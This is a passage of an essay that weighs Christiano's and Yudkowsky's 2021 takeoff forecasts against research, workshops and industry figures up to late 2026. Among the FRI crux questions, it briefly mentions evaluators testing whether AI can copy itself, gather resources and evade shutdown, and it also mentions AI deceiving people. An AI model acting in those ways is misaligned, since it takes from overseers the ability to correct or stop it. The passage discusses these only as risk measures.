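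The first two predictions failed. Garfinkel thought the third would probably fail too, because AI progress since 2008 had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, and Hanson had given these more weight. Hanson's record was mixed, since he had praised Cyc, which now looks like a dead end. Cyc was a project to write down human knowledge for computers by hand.

These failures support Yudkowsky's declining to forecast intermediate trends, because they give him a good reason to be more cautious about them. They also count against his confidence about the final outcome. His nanotechnology forecast, like his later one about AI, was that a sudden new technology would kill everyone by default. People can see that it was wrong because he gave it a date. Christiano made a similar complaint in June 2022, when he wrote that Yudkowsky would have lost many predictions over the previous ten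 years if he had made concrete ones. This is a weak argument by itself, because Christiano was guessing both what Yudkowsky would have predicted and how often he would have been wrong. But Yudkowsky's silence meant he couldn't refute the guess by pointing to a list of forecasts.

Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel had used the wrong standard. In a new field, he replied, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and people without obvious failures have usually avoided making big claims. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but valued him mainly for identifying which ideas and arguments deserve attention. He thought this mattered more than whether Yudkowsky's exact probabilities were right. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. He later added that someone can be early to an idea simply by being more confident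 than the evidence justifies.

I'd have to weigh these two replies differently for different purposes, but for forecasting a takeoff Garfinkel's distinction is the more useful one.

 Yudkowsky may have been right to raise the possibility of a sudden takeoff and still have given it too high a probability.

Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He narrowed his claim about takeoff, arguing only that very high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s because nobody had yet answered the main counterarguments. When critics objected that his examples were old, Garfinkel replied that old predictions are generally the easiest to judge. Someone who declines to make new predictions that can be checked will therefore be judged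 on old ones, including those he made at 20.

The argument continued in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post that revisits Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. One commenter said he would have made bad predictions if he had trusted his understanding of MIRI's writings. He had taken them to describe an AI that improves itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable exists. People now told him that this had never been a prediction, only something their view did not rule out. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was openly undecided about the speed of takeoff in his 2008 paper on AI risk, and stressed the need to be able to handle the fastest plausible case.

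A possibility can be important even if a view only allows for it and doesn't predict it. Someone who gives a very fast takeoff a 10% chance has good reason to prepare for it. Yudkowsky also used such possibilities to find gaps in Christiano's reasoning, and a counterexample doesn't have to be likely to reveal a gap. But neither use makes the possibility a prediction, so its advocate shouldn't claim credit if something like it happens, or lose much credit if it doesn't.

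The same discussion contains a reason not to rely too heavily on intermediate forecasts. A commenter who thought Christiano's record somewhat better than Yudkowsky's reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a gradual takeoff, as defined by his four-year doubling test. If the report is accurate, Christiano had come to think that takeoff would probably not be gradual, even though he trusted trends more than Yudkowsky did and had done better at forecasting the years before AGI.

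### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a smooth change producing an abrupt result is still the nuclear pile, where neutrons die out at a multiplication factor *k* of 0.999 and multiply at 1.001. He accepted that a pile just short of critical had existed before the first critical one, but said it came only an hour earlier. Earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power, so anyone tracking useful energy output would have had no warning.

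Physicists had another way to anticipate the critical point. Uranium constantly releases a few neutrons by itself, so some neutrons remain even in a pile below that point. If *S* new neutrons appear in each generation, the total settles at *S* + *Sk* + *Sk*² + …, which equals *S*/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1.

| Multiplication factor *k* | Neutrons per source neutron, 1/(1 − *k*) | Inverse, 1 − *k* |
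|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The neutron count rises slowly at first and then shoots up, but its inverse falls steadily and reaches zero at the critical point. If each new layer of the pile adds 0.01 to *k*, and the latest layer lowers the inverse from 0.10 to 0.09, the builders can predict that the pile will become critical nine layers later. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they stacked graphite and uranium, and followed an inverse measure towards zero to predict the critical layer. On 2 December they started the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

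AI research can be described in the same way, with human researchers as the steady source. Suppose each unit of progress leads, through better AI tools, to *k* further units. Total progress is then 1/(1 − *k*) times what humans would achieve alone. Christiano's AI that doubles the speed of the field corresponds to a *k* of 0.5, and a tenfold speed-up to 0.9. If *k* rose by 0.1 a year, research would reach double speed five years before the critical point, *k* = 1, and ten times the speed one year before. Everyone in the field would have years of warning even though the threshold was sharp.

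If a single discovery raised *k* from 0.2 to 1.1, there would be almost no warning, since research at 0.2 is only 25% faster than research by humans alone. The analogy therefore leaves open which man is right, because the answer depends on the size of the steps towards the threshold rather than its sharpness. Fermi's team could add thin layers and stop whenever they liked, but AI developers may not be able to do either.

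The length of each generation also matters. At a *k* of 0.9, the total takes about seven generations to reach half its final level. Neutron generations are short, so Fermi's team could wait for a steady reading. If one round of AI improvement takes six months, seven rounds take more than three years, and *k* could pass 1 before most of the speed-up had appeared. This would hide the approach to 1, as Yudkowsky expects, but slow rounds would also slow the growth that follows. Even at a *k* of 1.5, progress would take about ten months to double. For the approach to be hidden and the takeoff to last only days, the rounds would have to become much shorter after AI took over the work. Yudkowsky thought this could happen, because an AI might run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a human.

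Fermi's team also had a theory that AI researchers lack. They knew that the threshold was at exactly *k* = 1, and which measurement would reach zero there. Extending the recent trend in the neutron count would have given a much worse forecast, which supports Yudkowsky's distrust of extrapolating whatever measure is available, such as revenue or benchmark scores. But the team's ability to forecast the threshold counts against the idea that nobody can foresee a sharp threshold before reaching it. Anyone who uses the pile as a model for AI should say what the equivalent of *k* is, or admit that they don't know whether it is now 0.2 or 0.9.

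### When declining is honest

Someone who expects a discontinuity can honestly decline to forecast the years before it if he treats everything that happens in those years the same way. He has to say beforehand that he has no forecast of his own, or that he accepts the usual one. He then can't count a sudden advance as support for his view, since a smooth decade would not have counted against it. He also can't say that the advance should have surprised his opponents unless they had given it a low probability.

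His confidence about the end must also rest on something other than those events. The chess spectator can point to thousands of earlier games between players with similar ratings. Nobody has a record of earlier takeoffs, so the argument for a discontinuity has to rely on theory and on cases like human evolution, whose comparison with AI is disputed. That may be enough to take a discontinuity seriously, but it is hard to see how it could justify near-certainty about a sharp jump from someone who says he can't predict what happens before it.

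Yudkowsky met some of these conditions. He said openly that he would have no right to be surprised by either stagnation or a leap in Codex, and he told Christiano that he could earn credit by forecasting alone. He gave a number for the olympiad and deserves the one bit he won. He did not meet the conditions when he counted AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 against gradualists in general. Christiano's claim that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone against Yudkowsky has the same weakness, because it depends on forecasts that Yudkowsky never made.

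A forecaster who declines to predict intermediate trends gives up the most convincing evidence he could offer to people who can't judge his arguments. A policymaker who knows little about AI can check whether someone's last 20 predictions came true, but can't easily check an argument about the returns on cognitive investment. This was a large loss for Yudkowsky, who thought the danger was urgent and wanted people to act before it was obvious. He could have provided some of that evidence by publishing the ordinary trend forecasts he said he shared with Christiano, along with the few places where he expected something different.

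## Later searches for dividing observations, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 Cotra had offered to let someone else choose the questions, so that both sides could put probabilities on the same list. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its tournament on existential risk. It recruited people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI, paid them to argue for eight weeks, and asked them to find "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the long run. These questions would usually be settled by 2030.

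### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, started with a median probability of 0.1%. The concerned group, mostly AI safety researchers, started at 25%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and several participants attributed their change of mind to news from outside the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

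Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

A question's value to one person is the average improvement in that person's log score from learning the answer. The researchers express it as a share of the improvement the person would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. In their example, someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. That person's estimate of catastrophe would move to 28% if AI showed this and 15.7% if it didn't. The question scores about 2%, similar to the concerned group's best questions. A second score measures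 how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer.

The best question on this second score was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

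| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between the two is 22.7 percentage points. It would widen to about 30 if evaluators found the abilities and narrow to about 19 if they didn't. Using a pooled probability of 22% for the finding, the researchers expect an average gap of 21.48 points, which removes 5.35% of the disagreement. (Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. The difference probably comes from the logarithmic scale used for scoring.)

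Yael puts the probability of a positive finding at 31.5%, and by that estimate she should expect no narrowing, because her possible rise and fall cancel out. The average gap shrinks only because the pooled probability is lower than hers, which gives more weight to the negative finding that would reassure her. Blake hardly moves either way, so their views would move closer on average only because they disagree about the answer. A bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano had also required such a disagreement. A positive finding would favour Yael's forecast by 2.1 to 1, and a negative one would favour Blake's by about 1.2 to 1.

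The 5% figure is not direct evidence about takeoff, because the project was about the level of risk and counted a catastrophe after ten years of visible upheaval the same as one that came without warning. One of the concerned group's most informative questions was whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The five included Christiano and Soares, who had been on opposite sides in 2021.

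However, some of the questions are relevant to whether AI progress is gradual or discontinuous. The table gives each group's median forecast and the resulting likelihood ratios.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, the computing power needed to match the best result on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.15 to 1 for the sceptics |
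| By 2030, AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.09 to 1 for the sceptics |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.2 to 1 for the sceptics |
| By 2030, AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the sceptics | 1.13 to 1 for the concerned |

The 100-fold fall comes closest to testing for discontinuity. It resembles the 2021 proposal about a single innovation worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power, but has a fixed period and a much higher threshold. Christiano would presumably have given it a low probability, since he expected such gains to come in small steps. Yudkowsky's view allows a higher probability, although he might have expected the decisive gain to appear inside a laboratory rather than on a popular benchmark. Both groups thought the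 fall unlikely, and an observer would learn very little if it didn't happen.

The growth question had no value to the median person in either group. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, or thought 4% growth too ordinary to mean much. Both groups had also considered whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. One concerned participant said that surviving such a year would lower their estimate of the risk, because very powerful AI would by then exist and not have killed everyone. Similar reasoning from Yudkowsky had made growth hard to bet on.

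Views about danger poorly predict views about the next few years. On mathematics, the sceptics were the more optimistic group, and on AI coding the two groups' medians were nearly equal, at 65% and 70%. Even when people agree on an answer, they may interpret it differently. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that meets the written conditions.

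### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough computer chips to run the necessary copies of the AI. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so the 20% point corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra output.

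The calculation is like finding a journey time from a distance and a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100%. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. Davidson's best guess is a 10,000-fold increase, or four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

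He then added complications one at a time:

- If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years.
- A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gives about 12 years.
- Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy reduces this to about five.
- When he varies all the uncertain inputs together, the median is about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.8 years and a one-in-ten chance of more than 12.5.

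These results distinguish smooth progress from slow progress. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's curve to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. Davidson expected AI to far exceed human ability less than a year after it could do every cognitive task.

The two views of 2021 should differ widely on how long the intermediate stage will last. Davidson's simulation gives roughly an 85% chance that more than a year passes between the 20% and 100% marks. Yudkowsky never forecast this interval, but he expected little automation before AGI. If he had given 30%, an interval of more than a year would favour Davidson's forecast by about 2.8 to 1, or one and a half bits. That would be stronger evidence than the olympiad bet supplied, but it would arrive only after AI could do a fifth of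 the world's cognitive work.

Collecting it would also take some judgement. Davidson conceded that the share of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure and that the economy keeps adding new tasks. He considered using growth in output instead, because statisticians already measure it, but warned that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed any effect on output.

The rate of algorithmic progress is easier to check early. Davidson thought software was already doubling effective compute about once a year, which matches Christiano's 2021 estimate. At that rate, software alone would take about 13 years to cover Davidson's 10,000-fold gap, compared with a little over three years at the rate Yudkowsky had suggested.

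Davidson's model assumes that enough computing power would produce AGI with the methods of 2020 and that abilities improve continuously with research, so it rules out the possibility that AGI needs an insight missing from those methods. Davidson used his judgment to allow for this in his own estimate, which gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.3 years. The model also can't forecast when AI will become able to deceive people, so a slow climb from 20% to 50% would support Christiano's economic forecast without ruling out the kind of hidden threshold Yudkowsky described.

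### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read essays published in April 2025 brought new participants into the debate. "AI 2027", from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario, with dates, in which AI companies automate their own research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

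People from both camps met in July 2025 at a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, sets out what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and both teams revised it until it represented their views.

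Both teams thought AI might match or exceed human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Neither expected "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do remotely, before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely". Its members Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. In April they had given 2028, 2031 and 2031.

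This repeats the difficulty of 2021, but the positions differ. The AI 2027 team expects continuous progress, so it is closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky on whether weaker systems will come first. Its dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether automated research will lead to an explosion of ability or run into outside limits, such as the need for real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory just by enlarging language models. They expect AGI to need experience in the world, which would limit how fast it develops. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground between the two essays is hard to find.

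The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor both expected a high benchmark score before 2029, so such a score would do little to show which side is right. They disagree about what the score would mean. The AI 2027 team treats tests of AI research tasks as an important guide to how soon AI will automate that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a system could solve every problem in a programming test and still be unable to replace a programmer.

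The flight-booking example contains a better test, although it appears only in a footnote to the Asterisk essay. The AI 2027 team thought AI would plausibly overcome such failures within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would probably take much longer. Reliability on everyday errands could be measured before AGI, the predictions have approximate dates, and either team could turn out to be wrong. Neither team gave numerical probabilities, so nobody can yet say how strongly the result would favor one view over the other.

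According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This is a weak test for separating the two teams, because a failure by 2026 would not surprise either team. The AI 2027 team allowed that assistants might still be unreliable in 2029.

### Grading a published story

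"AI 2027" described what the next few years would look like, as Yudkowsky had asked Christiano to do in November 2021. Because the story has dates, its writers could later compare it with events. They reported that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, something the story placed two years after publication would happen after about three.

One critic pointed to a less favorable figure. The story depends on how much AI speeds up its developers' own software research, and the team itself estimated that this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted amount. This is a serious shortfall in the most important quantity, but it looks larger as a percentage than as a delay in months. If the speed-up were supposed to double every six months, 17% would put events about 15 months behind the story.

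The grades measure the speed of progress much better than its shape. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace could lead to the same explosion a few years later, or to a plateau. To tell which, an observer would need to know what Narayanan and Kapoor had expected for the same measures, and they published no matching list. Christiano had seen this problem in publishing forecasts alone. The story does let readers see which part of it is running late.

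### Early indicators of an intelligence explosion

The workshop also produced a list of things to measure. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, explain why the two camps had so much trouble finding a test. Participants were picturing the automation of AI research in at least four ways:

- AI does a growing share of the work, research speeds up tenfold and then a hundredfold, and each improvement helps to remove the next obstacle.
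- AI does a growing share of the work, but each improvement becomes harder to find, and progress levels off.
- AI automates some tasks and the rest hold everything back. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 10%, research could go at most ten times as fast.
- Automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

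Early data fits all four. Observers can interpret a model's struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a lasting limit or as poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, they can see the start of an intelligence explosion, or a sign that developers have automated the tasks that were easiest to specify and will soon run out of them. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

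They still wanted better measurements, and some of the ones they propose would divide the views of 2021 better than others.

| Proposed measure | Would the gradualist and discontinuity views expect different results? |
|---|---|
| How quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and setting research strategy | Yes. A gradualist expects useful systems at each stage, while a jump could bring the last stages almost together |
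| How much computing power developers need to reach a fixed training loss | Only if it falls suddenly, since both expect it to fall |
| The share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship | Yes. A gradualist expects it to spend years at middling values |
| How long companies use a model internally before releasing it | Hardly. Companies may hold a model back for commercial reasons on either view |
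| Whether companies stop hiring junior research engineers | Hardly, and in a fast takeoff hiring might change too late to warn anyone |

Two of these measures would be more useful together than alone. If AI came to deserve first authorship of most improvements while the computing power needed for a fixed loss fell no faster than before, the remaining human work would probably be holding research back. If both sped up, the first of the four pictures would gain support. But there may be little data on ideas and strategy until shortly before full automation, and a company could keep a large acceleration secret. Progress would then look abrupt to outsiders even if it had been gradual inside the company.

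*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) defines the explosion more exactly. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow, which has been true of AI for a long time. A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up even if developers add no more people or training compute. The paper derives the condition for this acceleration from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

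In a simplified loop, suppose research effort rises by *a*% when AI becomes 1% more capable, and yearly progress rises by *b*% when research effort rises by 1%. The growth rate of capability then increases over time only if *a* × *b* is above 1.

| | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | Change in the growth rate when capability doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with research | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Falls by 24% |
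| AI does all the research, with poor returns | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Falls by 19% |
| AI does all the research, with good returns | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% |

In the second row, progress slows even though humans do none of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that some writers have treated full automation as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. In this loop, the returns to research matter just as much as automation.

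The product plays a similar role to the multiplication factor in the nuclear pile. People who compared AI to a pile in 2021 had no quantity to track towards a threshold, and estimates of these elasticities might supply one. Both views can accept the threshold but would differ about the years before it. A gradualist should expect successive estimates to climb towards 1 while AI is already speeding up research considerably. Someone who expects a discontinuity should give a higher probability to a jump from a low value to above 1, or to a new kind of system for which the old estimates no longer hold.

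Neither side has published probabilities for such a series, and outsiders lack most of the data needed to estimate it. Companies know how much of their research AI does and how much AI speeds it up, but they disclose only some of this, and do so voluntarily. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on the CSET workshop's findings and proposes that companies disclose how well AI performs particular research tasks and how far they have automated their own work.

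## How the 2021 expectations compare with events to late 2026

By October 2026, companies had published enough about their sales, spending and research to test most of what Christiano and Yudkowsky had said in 2021 about the near future. Both had made many of these statements in passing. Christiano warned that his figures for 2024 would be easy to beat because he wasn't thinking hard about them, and Yudkowsky seldom gave figures. The outcomes are therefore better evidence of the quality of individual forecasts than of which view gained support.

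The first result came within weeks. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the Atari program EfficientZero in early November 2021, Yudkowsky first imagined an improvement of ten to a hundred times. Holden Karnofsky asked why a fourfold improvement should trouble Christiano, and Yudkowsky agreed that it shouldn't, because that much progress in two years was normal for software. DeepMind then published similar results, so outsiders had not pulled ahead of it. On 26 November Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point" to Christiano. He blamed the mistake partly on rushing in with exciting news, but accepted that his view had allowed for a big jump here and Christiano's had not.

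### Machine translation in 2024

On 4 November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano answered with several median guesses, including that the translation would be about as good as that of a fairly strong bilingual speaker who listens and types as fast as possible.

| Christiano's guess for 2024 | What happened | Result |
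|---|---|---|
| Good live translation into text, and probably into speech | OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation with GPT-4o in May 2024 | Right |
| Google has a fairly large lead | General models from several companies translated about as well or better | Wrong |
| About $0.01 a word | At GPT-4o's launch price, a dollar paid for nearly 40,000 words | Several hundred times too high |
| Revenue of tens of millions of dollars a year | Investors valued one translation company, DeepL, at $2 billion | Probably too low |
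| Not part of ordinary video calls | Google Meet offered translated captions, but added translated speech only in 2025 | Right for speech |

The error in the price is smaller than it looks, because later in the same conversation Christiano said he was happy to assume a price like GPT-3's, about 10,000 words per dollar.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about the method held up well. He thought GPT-3 understood text well enough that the same knowledge should suffice for very good translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first or joint first in most of the language pairs in a 2024 competition. Christiano had also expected a large language model to do the translating, but one with extra training on translation and most likely from Google. He had said Yudkowsky would spread his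 probability across more possible makers of the best product, so the result slightly favours Yudkowsky.

Christiano also guessed that month that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Tenfold growth would have made it worth $1 trillion by 2025, which it plainly was not. Twofold growth would have made it worth $1.6 billion, which is believable, but nobody measures the value of free translation. Christiano was almost certainly right that growth would be closer to twofold, although Yudkowsky had only said that large jumps in adoption were possible.

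### Self-driving cars and romantic chatbots

Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, a 10% chance of having reached about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still required a driver to supervise it, and Waymo offered driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Christiano's figures imply a 60% chance (2/3 × 0.9) that both companies would fall short. His forecast was respectable, but Yudkowsky gave no figures to compare it with.

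Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that AGI would kill everyone before anyone sold fully self-driving cars. He was wrong if Waymo's sale of driverless rides counts, but the question is still open if the test is a car that a private buyer can send anywhere.

It is harder to settle the near-bet on whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky had leaned towards the chatbots. In August 2025 the analytics firm Appfigures expected companion apps to earn about $120 million that year. Waymo gave roughly 15 million rides in 2025, which comes to $300 million at a guess of $20 each. Neither product was near its threshold on these figures.

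But people also use general chatbots for companionship, and subscription revenue doesn't show why they pay. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an animated companion to its chatbot Grok. If even a small share of all chatbot revenue counts as romantic, Yudkowsky may already have won. The definition of a romantic chatbot turned out to matter at least as much as the definition of self-driving, which the two men had worried about.

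### Coding tools and the growth of revenue

In September 2021 Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before the end. This describes the following years well. GitHub Copilot, which originally ran on OpenAI's Codex, mostly completed lines and functions. By 2025 programmers were giving whole tasks to agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs on their own.

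He greatly underestimated how much money AI coding tools would make. In his conversation with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, he guessed that Codex's value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting at $10 million in 2022, that gives $80 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. To go from $10 million to $1 billion in three years, the total would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year, even without counting competing products.

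Christiano declined to bet on this path against Yudkowsky, who would have won. Christiano had worried about commercial failure, but income instead rose far above the path, which was the kind of error he had said would surprise him. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. He deserves some credit for this, though stagnation wouldn't have surprised him either.

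Whether this was a jump depends on how much of the industry one counts. Claude Code went from no revenue to $1 billion a year within months of its release, but it entered a market that already existed. Copilot had been on sale for three years, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2024 that Copilot was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018.

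Revenue for the leading AI companies shows the same contrast. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30.5 billion. The survey where Cotra had recorded her forecasts gave a figure of $4.5 billion for a year earlier, but she later heard that $6.4 billion was more accurate. Revenue therefore grew about 6.8-fold during 2025 using the survey's figure, or 4.8-fold using the later one.

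Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's revenue and usage grew at a rate of about 80-fold a year in the first quarter of 2026 (*"It surprised us"*, Clubic, May 2026). At that rate, both would triple in three months. The company had planned for tenfold annual growth. Its annual revenue run rate was reportedly above $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI's was reportedly above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, The Business Times, August 2026).

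Together the two companies were earning at least $105 billion a year, 3.4 times the December total for all three. Over about eight months, that is a growth rate of about sixfold a year, much the same as in 2025. One company's growth differed sharply from its plan, while the total stayed close to its recent, very steep trend. This fits Christiano's expectation that large industries grow more smoothly than their parts, but the growth was much faster than any rate he had suggested.

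Cotra's forecasts suggest that the speed of this growth surprised gradualists generally. In December 2024 she expected the three companies' combined rate to reach about $17 billion by December 2025, a little over half the actual figure. Around the beginning of 2026, her median forecast for the end of that year was $110 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached by August. But she had overestimated progress on nearly all the benchmarks she forecast.

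Christiano's claim that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had recently been nearly as profitable has a mixed record. Selling general chatbots was hardly a business before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbot revenue is a clear exception. The biggest profits, however, went to Nvidia, which was already selling chips for AI in 2021. Its data centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, Fortune, August 2026), up from about $2.4 billion five years earlier, so it slightly more than doubled each year on average. Nvidia fits the claim in that its profits came from an established area, but with revenue growing this fast, that area had been much less profitable a year earlier.

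### Nvidia, investment and world output

Christiano's clearest failure also concerned Nvidia. He predicted that it would lose its large markup on AI chips and fall behind other companies that depended on AI, and he was happy to compare it with TSMC, which makes its chips. He had lost a similar bet in the year before this prediction, and said that the loss only made him like the bet more. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's share price had risen about sixfold from its level in September 2021, while TSMC's had not doubled. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% to 75% between the financial years ending in January 2022 and January 2025. Christiano lost to the market rather than to Yudkowsky, who made no counter-prediction.

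Christiano did much better on the growth of investment. He had expected annual research spending on AI and hardware to reach trillions of dollars. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion the year before. If they do, they will have invested more than $1.1 trillion in two years. Most of this pays for buildings and equipment, some of which are unrelated to AI, so it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's research figures.

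Yudkowsky at first thought that his model ruled out sums in the trillions. Annual spending and revenue had not reached that level by October 2026, but they were much closer to it than in 2021. He also said that a single AGI project costing over $50 billion would weakly favour Christiano. Alphabet alone planned to invest $195 to $205 billion in 2026, as SiliconANGLE (July 2026) reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. Much of that capacity serves search and cloud customers, so whether any AGI project has exceeded $50 billion depends on which spending counts as part of it.

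Christiano had said that a rise in total research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year would move him the other way. A 77% rise in investment is far smaller than that. One of his examples of things getting "crazy" before AGI was Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Alphabet's total investment is now on that scale, though only part of it goes to research.

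World output has stayed on trend. It grew by more than 6% in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic, the kind of rebound Yudkowsky had wanted to exclude from a bet. Since then it has grown by between 3% and 4% a year. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.3% for the year, a rate at which output doubles in about 21 years.

Yudkowsky predicted that growth would stay on trend, and Christiano gave no date for it to speed up, so ordinary growth is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If Christiano had given a 10% chance that AI would push growth off its trend by 2026, and Yudkowsky 1%, ordinary growth would favour Yudkowsky by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

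AI investment is still small compared with the world economy. The four companies' planned $725 billion is about 0.6% of world output (roughly $117 trillion a year), and the increase over 2025 is less than 0.3% of world output. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 21 September 2021, Christiano expected computer hardware and software to make up 10 to 20% of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. His forecast of a four-year doubling applies to that later period.

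### The speed of AI research

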